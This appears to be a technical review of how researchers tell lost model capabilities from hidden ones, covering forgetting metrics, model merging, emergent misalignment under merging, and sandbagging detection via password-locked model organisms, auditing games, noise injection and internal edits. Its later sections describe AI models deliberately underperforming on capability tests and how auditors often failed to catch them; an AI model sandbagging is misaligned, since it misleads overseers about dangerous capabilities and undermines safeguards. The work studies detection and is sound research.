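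Average accuracy can hide forgetting, since a model that forgets 100 facts and learns 100 others keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare each question before and after a stage of training. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that go from right to wrong. On a multiple-choice test with k options, some of these changes are only lucky guesses that turn unlucky, so they subtract an estimate of chance:

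adjusted forgetting = F − [(1 − a) / (k − 1)] × (1 − b),

or zero if that is negative. Here a and b are the accuracies before and after. The term in square brackets estimates how many of the original right answers were guesses.

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 per cent, and F is 10 per cent, the correction is (0.2 / 3) × 0.3, or 2 points. Adjusted forgetting is then 8 per cent, although Harmon and colleagues give about 6 for this example.

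The formula can also show forgetting where there is none. Suppose a model knows 73.3 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 80 per cent, and training changes nothing it knows. It guesses 6.7 per cent right the first time, and three quarters of those go wrong when it guesses again, so F is 5 per cent. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points and counts the remaining 3.7 as forgetting. It treats a lucky guess as no more likely to go wrong the second time than any other answer, although the model is still guessing. Testers can measure this error by running the unchanged model twice and counting how many answers flip.

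Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, calling forgetting low if it was below 10 per cent and moderate if it was from 10 to 20 per cent. Further pretraining on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting, as did instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning did the most harm to knowledge of culture and general facts, but improved mathematics. Training base models on step-by-step reasoning caused little forgetting overall but a lot on cultural questions.

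Some of this is a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, so the scoring software couldn't reliably find the answer. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial forgetting. In one of its experiments, a model that had learned eight tasks in turn scored 2.95 per cent on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing would do much better. This suggests that the model often answered in the wrong form, for example with a word or image coordinates instead of the required letter.

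Zheng and colleagues' experiment contradicts Chen and colleagues' view that a wrong answer in the right form is a true loss of knowledge. Zheng's two tasks used the same kinds of questions, so the model's wrong answers on Task 0 probably had the right form, yet retraining recovered nearly all the facts.

### From the tests to a verdict

The table below combines the tests for a model that does badly on an old task. "Recovery" is its accuracy on the held-out part after retraining. The never-trained model should have had the same training except for the old task, and it gets the same retraining. A probe counts as "above controls" only if it also beats a probe on the never-trained model. The verdicts assume the model isn't deliberately hiding the skill, because a model that does so might also resist retraining.

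| Direct accuracy | Fresh probe | Recovery | Never-trained model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Above controls | High | Low | The skill, or the knowledge it needs, survived but the model stopped showing it |
| Low | No better than controls | High | Low | It survived in a form this probe can't read |
| Low | Above controls | High | High | Some old information survived, but the retraining may have taught the skill |
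| Low | No better than controls | High | High | No evidence that anything survived, since retraining alone can teach the task |
| Low | Above controls | Low | Low | Some information survived, but this amount of retraining doesn't restore the skill |
| Low | No better than controls | Low | Low | The capability is absent within this budget |
| Low | Either | Between the other two outcomes | Lower than recovery | Part of it survived; the share recovered estimates how much |

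## What do merged models lose, and what do they keep but fail to use?

If a merged model fails a task that one of its parents could do, merging may have destroyed what the task requires, or the readout may just no longer fit the representations.

### The arithmetic of merging

If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two trained models of the same design, the simplest merge is a weighted average:

θ = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂.

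Federated averaging repeats this step after every round of local training, usually with more than two models.

Task arithmetic works with weight differences instead. It requires n parents that all started from the same base model, with weights θ₀, and adds up what fine-tuning changed in each:

θ = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + (θₙ − θ₀)].

With λ = 1/n, this is the plain average again. A larger λ gives every parent's changes more weight. Some methods edit the differences first. TIES, for example, drops small changes and resolves conflicts where a weight rose in one parent and fell in another. Many merges combine only adapters, compact sets of weight changes that fine-tuning adds to a frozen base model.

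*Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (Phan, Cha and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which the plain average is the best choice. Each parent must be at the lowest point of its own task's loss, and the loss must rise equally steeply in every direction. Real networks don't meet the second condition. Suppose a single weight θ has a loss of 5θ² on task A and 0.5(θ − 1)² on task B, so the parents' weights are 0 and 1. Their average, 0.5, has a loss of 1.25 on A and 0.125 on B. Accounting for the steepness would give a weight of 1/11 and reduce the total loss from about 1.38 to 0.45.

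The parents' hidden units also need to match. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, provided their connections move with them. If unit 1 detects stripes and unit 2 detects spots in one network, and the reverse holds in the other, averaging produces two units that each half-detect both. Fine-tuning both parents from the same base model usually keeps the units in place. Even when the units match, the merged network's activations may have a different distribution from the parents', and rescaling the activations can repair some merges that look like failures.

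### Do the old heads still fit?

In *MOMA*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that merging mostly rotates representations away from heads that are still intact. They merge only the encoders (all the layers below the head) and keep each task's fine-tuned head. They use eight image tasks with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and five text tasks with BERT.

Kong and colleagues' first evidence is a set of plots made with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. The merged representations form clear clusters by class, even where the merged model's accuracy is poor. But the paper says the plots "incorporate the ground-truth label information" and doesn't explain how. If the labels only determine the colours, the clusters come from the representations, though t-SNE can exaggerate how far apart they are. If the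 labels also helped to place the points, almost any representation would show clusters. The plots also leave out the base model, so readers can't tell which clusters come from fine-tuning.

Kong and colleagues took five labelled examples per class and assigned each new text to the class whose examples were closest on average. On DBpedia, which has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, the plain average of the five encoders scored 55.1 per cent with the old head and 91.5 per cent with this method. Retraining the head on five examples per class raised accuracy to 95.8 per cent, close to the separate fine-tuned model's 98.8 per cent, so the old head was clearly the main problem on DBpedia. On Yelp, where the task is to predict a review's star rating, the closest-examples method scored 42.1 per cent, below the old head's 49.8 per cent. Retraining the head helped by less than two points, leaving accuracy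 well below the fine-tuned model's 60.4 per cent.

To test for a rotation, Kong and colleagues fit a matrix R with RᵀR = I, which preserves all lengths and angles (it may also include a reflection). They choose R to bring the merged representations as close as possible to the fine-tuned model's representations of the same inputs. For a representation h and a row w of the head's weights,

w · (Rh) = (Rᵀw) · h,

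so they can rotate the head instead and add nothing to the model. Their full method, MOMA, also learns a mask that shrinks or removes some of the weight changes in the merged encoder.

An earlier method, the "representation surgery" of Yang and colleagues (2024), leaves the encoder and head unchanged. It trains an extra module between them to move the merged representations towards the fine-tuned ones. ProbSurgery is a later variant that also models uncertainty. Applied to encoders merged by task arithmetic, the repairs gave these average accuracies in per cent:

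| Repair | What it changes | Image tasks | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 69.1 | 64.3 |
| Closest examples | Replaces the head | 76.6 | 69.5 |
| Rotation | Rotates the head | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| Head retrained on few examples | Adjusts the head | 78.8 | 71.8 |
| Representation surgery | Adds a module before the head | 80.9 | 74.4 |
| ProbSurgery | Adds a module before the head | 87.0 | 75.7 |
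| MOMA | Rotates the head and edits the encoder | 88.2 | 76.3 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | No merging | 90.5 | 76.3 |

A rotation alone recovers 8 of the 12 points lost on text, but only 7.3 of the 21.4 points lost on images. Kong and colleagues call the mismatch predominantly a rotation because replacing the rotation with an unrestricted linear map, while keeping the mask, adds only 1.7 points on images and 0.2 on text. But the mask changes the encoder, so a repair that includes it can't show that the encoder was intact beforehand. On images, the mask also supplies more of MOMA's gain than the rotation does.

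ProbSurgery is better evidence that the merged image encoder kept most of the information, because it recovers 84 per cent of the loss without changing the encoder. But its added module could also learn part of the task from the fine-tuned models it is trained to imitate. One could check this by attaching the same module to the base encoder and training it the same way.

Kong and colleagues ran a control of this kind for text. With the heads retrained on a few examples, the base model averaged 22.0 per cent, not far above the 16.4 per cent expected from guessing, while the merged model reached 71.8 per cent. So the few examples didn't teach the tasks from scratch. There is no such comparison for images, where it matters more because CLIP's features support good classifiers on many image tasks even without fine-tuning.

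Kong and colleagues also fit MOMA on the test inputs, without their labels. Using the test inputs explains only part of the gain. When fit on a tenth of them, MOMA still reached 83.2 per cent on images and 75.0 per cent on text.

### Can parents be truly incompatible?

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, argue that some failures occur because certain tasks can't share a model, not because of a mismatched head. They fine-tuned language models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, and merged each set of eight using five methods. They also merged 25 random groups of eight adapters for Mistral-7B. In about two thirds of those groups, at least one task lost more than 30 per cent of its original score.

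The losses were very uneven. These are some results for the plain average of the Qwen2.5-14B models:

| Task | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 97.1 | 95.1 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 95.9 | 89.0 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 88.7 | 62.4 |
| WNLI: what does a pronoun refer to? | 84.5 | 12.7 |

Merging loss varied strongly with the task (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) but not significantly with the merging method (p = 0.575). Cao and colleagues conclude that the tasks themselves are incompatible.

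The scores suggest another possibility, that the merged models' representations are intact but their readout has shifted. All five merges of the 7B models scored exactly 63.2 per cent on QQP, which is also the share of question pairs in its development set that don't mean the same thing. These merges probably answered "no" every time. In the example of the network with two numbers, a shifted readout caused the same failure although the representation was intact, and a new offset could repair it.

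The WNLI result is stranger because the task has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The percentages fit a test of 71 questions, of which the merged model got 9 right. If it gave a valid answer each time, reversing every answer would give 87.3 per cent, more than before merging. It may instead have answered in a form the scoring software couldn't read. Neither case would show that the model had lost the information, and Cao and colleagues didn't try a fresh probe or a retrained readout.

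They do offer a measure that predicts which merges fail. For each pair of parents, they computed the average distance between their last-layer representations of the same inputs. When they merged Qwen2.5-3B models in pairs, a larger distance went with a larger loss for four of the five methods (p between 0.001 and 0.006). None of four measures of conflict between the weights correlated significantly with the loss. But we can't use distance to distinguish the two explanations, because a rotation also moves representations far apart while keeping all their information.

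The same problem affects their theorem. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two parents' representations, as a root mean square over inputs. A merged model has one representation per input, so it can't be close to both of those parents. If they are 10 units apart, the merge is at least 5 units from one of them. In squared distance, no merge can get below Δ²/4 for its worst parent. The theorem adds that some weighted average comes within

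Δ² × d / (2(d + 1)),

where d is the number of dimensions. This is close to Δ²/2 in a large model. The paper's introduction wrongly presents this second figure as the lower limit.

These are limits on distance, and a merged model can be far from its parents yet easy to read with a new head. The theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the parents has a low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in accuracy.

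Cao and colleagues tested the measure's practical use by replacing one badly matched task in a group of eight. The group's worst loss fell from 70.8 per cent to between 17.8 and 19.1 per cent. However, they had removed the task that collapsed, so much of that improvement was guaranteed.

### Better grammar, worse mathematics

Probes on merged language models can improve while the models' own answers get worse. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B with one specialised in mathematics, and separately with one specialised in code, using five merging methods for each pair. They tested the models on benchmarks of reasoning, science and mathematics, and trained linear probes on the models' last layers for more than 160 linguistic tasks.

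The merged models mostly scored between their parents on benchmarks, except on hard competition mathematics, where they fell short. But on probes for morphology (the structure of words) and syntax (the structure of sentences), nearly all merges with the mathematics model scored higher than both parents. Simple methods such as averaging did better than TIES on both kinds of test, especially the benchmarks.

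Sigrist and Waldis report a weak ranking correlation between the two kinds of result, but their figures are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves rather than their ranks. The strongest, for morphology and syntax, were between 0.14 and 0.33. With thirteen models (ten merges and three parents), a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the data may show no relation.

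They cite Hewitt and Liang's paper but report no control task, selectivity score or untrained-model baseline. They do compare the models with the shared base model, from which linguistic properties were harder to decode than from the specialised parents. This suggests that further training made these properties easier to decode, but it doesn't explain why merging would make them easier still.

One possible reason is that merging makes words easier to identify. A language model's last layer helps predict the next word, so it may discard some detail about the current one. If merging disrupts this, the layer could keep more information about the current word, which a probe could use to guess whether the word is plural or in the past tense. A control task would test this by training a probe on random word labels. If accuracy on those labels rose as much as accuracy on morphology, the better probe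 scores would not be evidence of better grammar.

Linguistic probes also can't explain the fall in mathematics performance. A model may represent every noun and verb in a problem correctly and still be unable to solve it. It would be more relevant to probe for a running total in a calculation or the current value of a variable in a program. If such a probe did as well on the merged model as on the mathematics parent, and better than on the base model, the merged model would have kept at least some of the information it was failing to use.

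### What happens to traits that nobody trained for?

Fine-tuning can produce unintended abilities and habits. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, call these emergent capabilities and compare how well they and the intended ones survive merging. Their first example is emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to general questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. "Misalignment" here means harmful behaviour, not a mismatched readout.

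They merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. The two teach different things, but both make a model broadly harmful. As a comparison, they merged the medical adapter with a benign one. The table gives the share of broad harmfulness that remained, in per cent. For the harmful pair, 100 per cent means the weighted average of the two parents' rates:

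| Base model and partner | Partner's weight 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmful partner | 89 | 84 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign partner | 78 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful partner | 92 | 86 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign partner | 77 | 30 | 1 |

Over all the mixing weights they tried, the shared trait kept 83 to 96 per cent of its strength. With an equal share of a benign adapter, almost nothing remained. (For Llama, the paper's text gives 0 per cent at this point and its table 1 per cent.)

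These figures count harmful answers, so they don't show that the trait is gone from the weights. An equal merge still contains half of the harmful adapter's changes. Zhou and Rodolà didn't probe or retrain the merged models. Either test could show whether the trait is easier to bring back in them than in the base model.

Two of their controls make the comparison between trained and emergent abilities fairer. The first corrects for what the base model can already do:

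retention = (merge − base) / (original − base).

This is calculated like the share recovered after unlearning, with the base model in place of the never-trained one. If a fine-tuned model scores 90 per cent on yes-or-no questions, a merge 84 and the base model 50, retention is (84 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 85 per cent. Subtracting the base score doesn't change the harmfulness scores, because the base models scored zero.

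The second control replaces the partner with an adapter of random numbers, scaled to the same size as the original in each part of the network. A benign partner might remove harmful behaviour because its training taught it to answer well. A random adapter has learned nothing, so any loss must come from shrinking the original changes and adding noise. The results in per cent were:

| Harmful adapter | Broad harm kept | Narrow harm kept |
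|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 38 | 67 |
| Qwen, financial | 87 | 88 |
| Llama, medical | 36 | 56 |
| Llama, financial | 60 | 68 |

"Narrow harm" means bad advice in the area the adapter was trained on. The table's caption gives the random adapter's weight as 0.5, but its rows list 0.25. The 0.25 figure is more plausible, because almost no harm remained at 0.5 with a benign adapter. At 0.25, the random adapter removed about as much of the medical adapters' broad harm as the benign adapter did, so the benign adapter's training isn't needed to explain the loss.

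Narrow harm also persisted more than broad harm when the harmful adapter was merged with a real benign one. The difference was significant in 22 of 28 comparisons and never significant in the other direction. On Qwen, with a benign weight of 0.4, the medical adapter kept 37 per cent of its narrow harm and 10 per cent of its broad harm. A tester who asks only general questions might therefore pass a merged model that still gives dangerous medical advice.

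### A skill that only joint training produced

Zhou and Rodolà's other example is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. One parent learned to classify activations, and the other learned to answer questions about the instructions in the observed model's prompt. A third oracle learned both tasks together. None of the oracles had practised the test task, which was to name a secret word that another model had been fine-tuned to conceal.

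Each parent named the word in at most 9.5 per cent of cases, merges of the two in 6.2 to 12.6 per cent, and the jointly trained oracle in 23.7 per cent. The best merge therefore reached 53 per cent of the joint oracle's score on naming, compared with 84 per cent of its score on classifying activations after the base-model correction. These percentages don't cleanly measure which skill is more fragile, because naming a word is much harder than answering yes or no, and a small fault may harm it more.

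To explain the shortfall, Zhou and Rodolà looked for the weighted sum of the parents' weight changes that came closest to the joint oracle's:

minimise ‖J − aP₁ − bP₂‖² over a and b.

J is the joint oracle's weight change, and P₁ and P₂ are those of the parents. The parents' span is the set of all sums aP₁ + bP₂. The best such sum accounted for 37 per cent of the squared size of J on Qwen3-8B and 30 per cent on Gemma-2-9B, so 63 to 70 per cent lay outside the span. Choosing a and b separately for each part of the network raised the share accounted for by only three percentage points.

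Gradually adding the missing part back raised accuracy on Qwen almost in a straight line, from 9.7 per cent with none of it to 23.7 per cent with all of it. The missing part alone scored zero. These results are good evidence that this particular joint oracle depends on changes outside the span.

The 63 per cent figure doesn't prove that no point inside the span has the skill, because networks with different weights can do the same thing. A second joint oracle, trained with another random seed, might also lie mostly outside the first one's direction and still find the words equally well. Training one would show how unusual 63 per cent is. The direct evidence that the span lacks the skill is that every merge the researchers tried fell far short.

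Merging might also bring back behaviour that one parent had learned to suppress. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, reports that models told to give only the answer wrote out their reasoning 3 to 15 times as often after merging. But that ratio compares an adapter trained on medical texts with one trained to follow instructions, each used alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of merging them.

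### Testing a merged model

A tester who wants to know whether a merged model has lost a skill can proceed in five steps:

1. Test every parent on every task. This shows which parents have the skill. If several share it, the merge should keep more of it than if only one does.
2. Test the base model in the same way and subtract its score. Otherwise, the merge gets credit for what the base model could do before any fine-tuning.
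3. Test the merge at several mixing weights, and dilute the skilled parent with a random adapter of equal size at the same weights. If the real partner does no more damage than the random one, there is no need to assume a conflict between the tasks.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the skilled parent, the merge and the base model, with a control task or surface baseline suited to the data. The probe and readout scores of the parent and the merge show how much of the drop comes from the readout. If the merge's probe does no better than the base model's, its success isn't evidence that anything from fine-tuning survived.
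5. Briefly repair the merge and score it on examples the repair didn't use. The mildest repair needs no labels. Phan and colleagues, for instance, adjust the merged model, such as its last layer, until its representations match those from before the merge. If that fails, the tester can retrain the head on a few labelled examples, and then all the weights, giving the base model the same training each time.

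Cao and colleagues report only two scores for the WNLI collapse, the parent model's on its own task and the merged model's. Suppose a few dozen training examples brought the merged model from 12.7 back to about 84 per cent but left the base model near 50. The merged model would then have kept most of what the task requires. If both models ended near 50 per cent, the skill would count as absent, at least when tested with that many examples.

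## Can a model that withholds a skill be told from one that lacks it?

A language model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Its low score may look just like that of a model that can't do the task. Developers test models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, to decide what safeguards they need, so mistaking a withheld skill for a missing one could lead developers to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

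To test whether a method detects sandbagging, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. They build these models, called "model organisms", to do badly under one known condition and well under another. The score in the second condition shows what the model can do, which researchers don't know for an ordinary model that fails a test.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models that show a skill only if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise answer like a much weaker model. They tried to bring out the skill without the password, then compared the model's score with its score when given the password.

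One definition distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to typical inputs for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. The prompt must not supply the skill itself. In a translation test, for example, it could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French-English dictionary. This is narrower than the Codex definition, which also counts a capability that appears after a little fine-tuning.

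Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models' skills in programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the first three, which need long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, and even skills locked with a different password.

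### Does elicitation reveal the skill or teach it?

A higher score after fine-tuning on demonstrations doesn't prove that the model had the skill before, because the demonstrations may have taught it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own good answers, may only make existing behaviour more common.

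As in a recovery test, the most direct control is to give the same training to a model that lacks the skill. If the suspect model's score goes from S₀ to S₁ and the comparison model's from C₀ to C₁, then

excess gain = (S₁ − S₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

Suppose training raises the suspect model from 30 to 75 per cent and the comparison model from 30 to 40. The kind of teaching that worked on the comparison model explains 10 points of the suspect model's 45-point gain, leaving an excess gain of 35 points.

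A good comparison model is hard to find. A smaller model may lack the skill, but it may also learn more slowly, so its small gain doesn't rule out the possibility that training taught the larger model the skill. A model of the same size and design that never saw the relevant material would be better, but training one could cost as much as training the original.

Testers can also use demonstrations that contain too little to teach the skill, such as a single solved programming problem. In one experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes. The locked models stayed less accurate than with the password but became more accurate than Llama 7B, so they can't simply have copied the extra accuracy from it.

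How quickly a model improves is another clue, because a hidden skill should return after a few examples, while a new one should grow as the examples cover more of the task. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* develops formal definitions of this distinction between eliciting a skill and teaching it. But a model that isn't hiding anything may also improve quickly, for instance because it needed to see the answer format. Slow improvement doesn't prove that a skill was absent either, since the locked multiple-choice skill needed hundreds of examples to return.

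### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods with auditors who didn't know which models were sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared the models, and a blue team of the same size audited them.

The ten models were split evenly between a trial game and a final one, each with two sandbagging models and three benign ones. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it, and the password could not contain any help with the task. A benign model could score at most 5 points below the model it was made from. The red team could also give models harmless quirks to provoke false alarms.

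The blue team could compare each model with a small one they knew to be benign, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not with the other suspects. In the trial game, they caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The final game was much harder. In its first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, they had 80 more and could fine-tune on up to 16 correct demonstrations from a stronger model. These are the probabilities they gave for each model being a sandbagger, in per cent:

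| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one computer-security test | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Benign, a copy of the small trusted model | 95 | 95 |

The blue team classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. Even the team's correct verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong evidence. It was 92 per cent confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, but only 75 per cent confident about the security test, where Oak was actually sandbagging.

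Yew was the trusted model, the blue team's own benign reference, with extra layers that did not change what it computed. The blue team expected such a large model to be more capable, found its weak results suspicious, and flagged it.

Reading transcripts worked in the trial game, where one sandbagging model made obviously intentional mistakes. It failed on the model Cedar, whose wrong answers resembled those of a weaker but honest model. Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, but benign models often improved as much as sandbagging ones.

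Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was the most effective method, restoring Cedar's full performance and leading the blue team to identify it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security test, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with only 13 for the password. Most of the gain came from something other than the locked skill, so a large gain can reveal that a model is sandbagging but doesn't measure by how much.

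Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. On noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a single demonstration was enough to teach a model moves it could repeat to win. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which tends to inflate the gains of both sandbagging and benign models.

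Training on examples from unrelated tasks didn't solve the problem. A programming example raised the trusted model's reasoning score by 10 points, as much as a reasoning example did. Cedar's security score rose by 17 points after training on a science question, but Oak's didn't improve after training on other tasks. Training on unrelated examples can therefore fail to expose a model that sandbags on only one test. Training the models to comply with harmful requests, which had restored hidden skills in some earlier studies, didn't improve either sandbagging model's performance.

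Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same base model, and the tests all had clear right answers. The red team had also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that reasons about when to sandbag might resist retraining better, or it might reveal the sandbagging in its reasoning. For now, they recommend fine-tuning models on the tests of dangerous capabilities before relying on the scores. This can remove underperformance without anyone deciding whether it was deliberate.

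### Noise injection

Random changes to a model's weights usually make it worse. If they make it much better, they may have disrupted whatever was holding its score down. Noise injection, a method that researchers proposed in 2024, uses this as a sign of sandbagging. The tester adds random noise of several strengths to the weights and computes

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise.

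The test needs honest models as a control because the best of several scores tends to be high by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent, and the tester asks it 100 questions at each of five noise levels, none of which affects its accuracy. If the errors are independent, the best score will average about 56 per cent, a ratio of 1.12 to the true accuracy.

After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this method on Cedar and Oak. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but small. If the reported spreads are standard deviations and the ratios are roughly normal, a sandbagged task has a higher ratio than one where the model performed well only about 66 per cent of the time. Models that had merely been told to underperform typically had a ratio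 of about 2.

Other tests of noise on locked models had similar results. Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, found noise "surprisingly ineffective" on a model with locked mathematical skills. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried noise on 11 password-locked models and recovered 0 to 3 per cent of the gap between locked and honest accuracy.

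Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got better results with noise in some tests in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They instructed four models to underperform on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Noise raised the accuracy of three models by 29.2, 24.2 and 8.8 points and lowered that of the fourth by 1.4 points. Two password-locked models reached only about 16 per cent accuracy with noise, but 58 and 51 per cent with five worked examples in the prompt.

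Even a real improvement may not reveal a skill. On WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, noise raised one model's accuracy from 14.5 to 24.7 per cent. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the noise may only have turned wrong answers into random ones. In that case, the original score is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the improved one, because a model that gives valid answers but scores far below chance must usually be able to identify the right answer to avoid it.

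### Setting one value inside the network

Le and colleagues restore hidden skills by changing a model's representations, with no further training. Their method, reference-grafting, has four steps:

1. Run the locked model on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and record the representation of the last token at each layer.
2. Subtract the average representation without the password from the average with it, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction v.
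3. Record t, the average value along v when the password is present.
4. On new questions without the password, replace each representation h with h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv.

The value t is the same for every question, and a search chooses up to five layers to edit. On held-out science questions, the edits recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap in all 11 models, while fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent.

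The edit takes its values from a capable reference, the same model with its password, but there is strong evidence that the edited model supplies the answers itself. A fixed value can't encode that the answer is B to one question and D to the next. Two pairs of recordings were enough to recover 97 per cent of the gap in two models, and they can hardly have contained the science needed for all the test questions. A direction fitted on school science also unlocked knowledge of hazardous biology.

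Le and colleagues used two controls. Editing along a random direction recovered almost nothing, so the effect depends on the direction. The original edit left the honest model's accuracy intact, so it did no general damage. Neither control shows what the edit would do to a model that lacks the skill. To test that, researchers could train a password lock into a model that never learned the subject and apply the same procedure. If its score stayed near chance, the edit would have revealed a skill the other models already had.

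This control would matter more if the reference were a different model, an option Le and colleagues raise for models that never behave honestly on their own. It would be essential if a tester copied a capable model's whole representation of each question, because that representation could contain the answer.

The locks in these experiments may also have been easy to undo. Le and colleagues describe accuracy without the password as near chance, but their largest model scored 98 points higher with the password than without it, so its locked accuracy was at most 2 per cent. Such a model probably works out the right answer and then avoids it, so the edit may only have to reverse the last step. In a harder test, locked models imitated a weaker model's code. Grafting recovered 92 to 105 per cent of the gap in three coding models, but 39 per cent in a general one.

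Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) argue in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that the edit also works only if it is made after the early layers have finished marking the prompt as one to underperform on and before a later layer determines the answer. Editing one layer between those points restored the skill in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 per cent. The edit failed on models whose lock disturbs the representations throughout a band of layers.

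Le and colleagues found that the result on one such model depended on the scoring. Grafting seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap when they scored only the answer letter, but it recovered 35 per cent when the model also had to write coherent text.

### Switching off attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that change when it sandbags. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers recorded every head's output on 400 questions, first with an instruction to answer correctly and then with an incentive to answer wrongly. They linked the heads whose outputs varied together most strongly and sorted them into groups. Under the incentive, heads had fewer links within their own groups. The researchers then took the heads that had lost the most links and set their output to zero at the last token of the prompt.

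The experiment covered four models and four ways of forming the groups. In all 16 combinations, switching off the selected heads recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads did on average. This remained true when the random heads came from the same layers or had similar numbers of links. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. A stricter comparison would count how many random sets did as well as the selected one, since a few could match it even when the average is lower.

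Switching off attention heads adds nothing from outside the model, so it can't supply a skill the model lacks. It can still raise a score by turning deliberate errors into guesses, so the result should be compared with chance. On the two password-locked models, whose skills were locked by training, it added at most 1.4 points to what other methods had already recovered.

A second version of the method trains a small number of new weights for each selected head on correct demonstrations. Accuracy on the password-locked models rose to about 52 per cent, well above the 18 to 39 per cent that fine-tuning achieved. But this training could teach a model new skills as well as reveal hidden ones. The demonstrations came from MMLU, and the trained heads also improved scores on two other tests, so simple memorisation is unlikely. The model may still have learned something general about answering multiple-choice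 questions. On the locked models, five worked examples in the prompt did about as well or better without any training.

| Intervention | Could it import the skill? | Control that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Set a fixed value along one direction | It can't carry answers to individual questions | The same procedure on a model that lacks the skill |
| Copy a capable model's representation of each question | Yes, it may contain the answer | The same copying into a model that lacks the skill |
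| Switch off heads | No, but it may turn errors into guesses | Comparison with chance and with random heads |
| Train selected heads on correct answers | Yes | The same training on a model that lacks the skill |

### Probes for sandbagging

Researchers can use a probe to check for signs of sandbagging while a model answers, without retraining the model. In the auditing game, the blue team trained linear probes on statements that a model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tests, and later analysis found lower scores when Cedar had its password. This was probably the best evidence available in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

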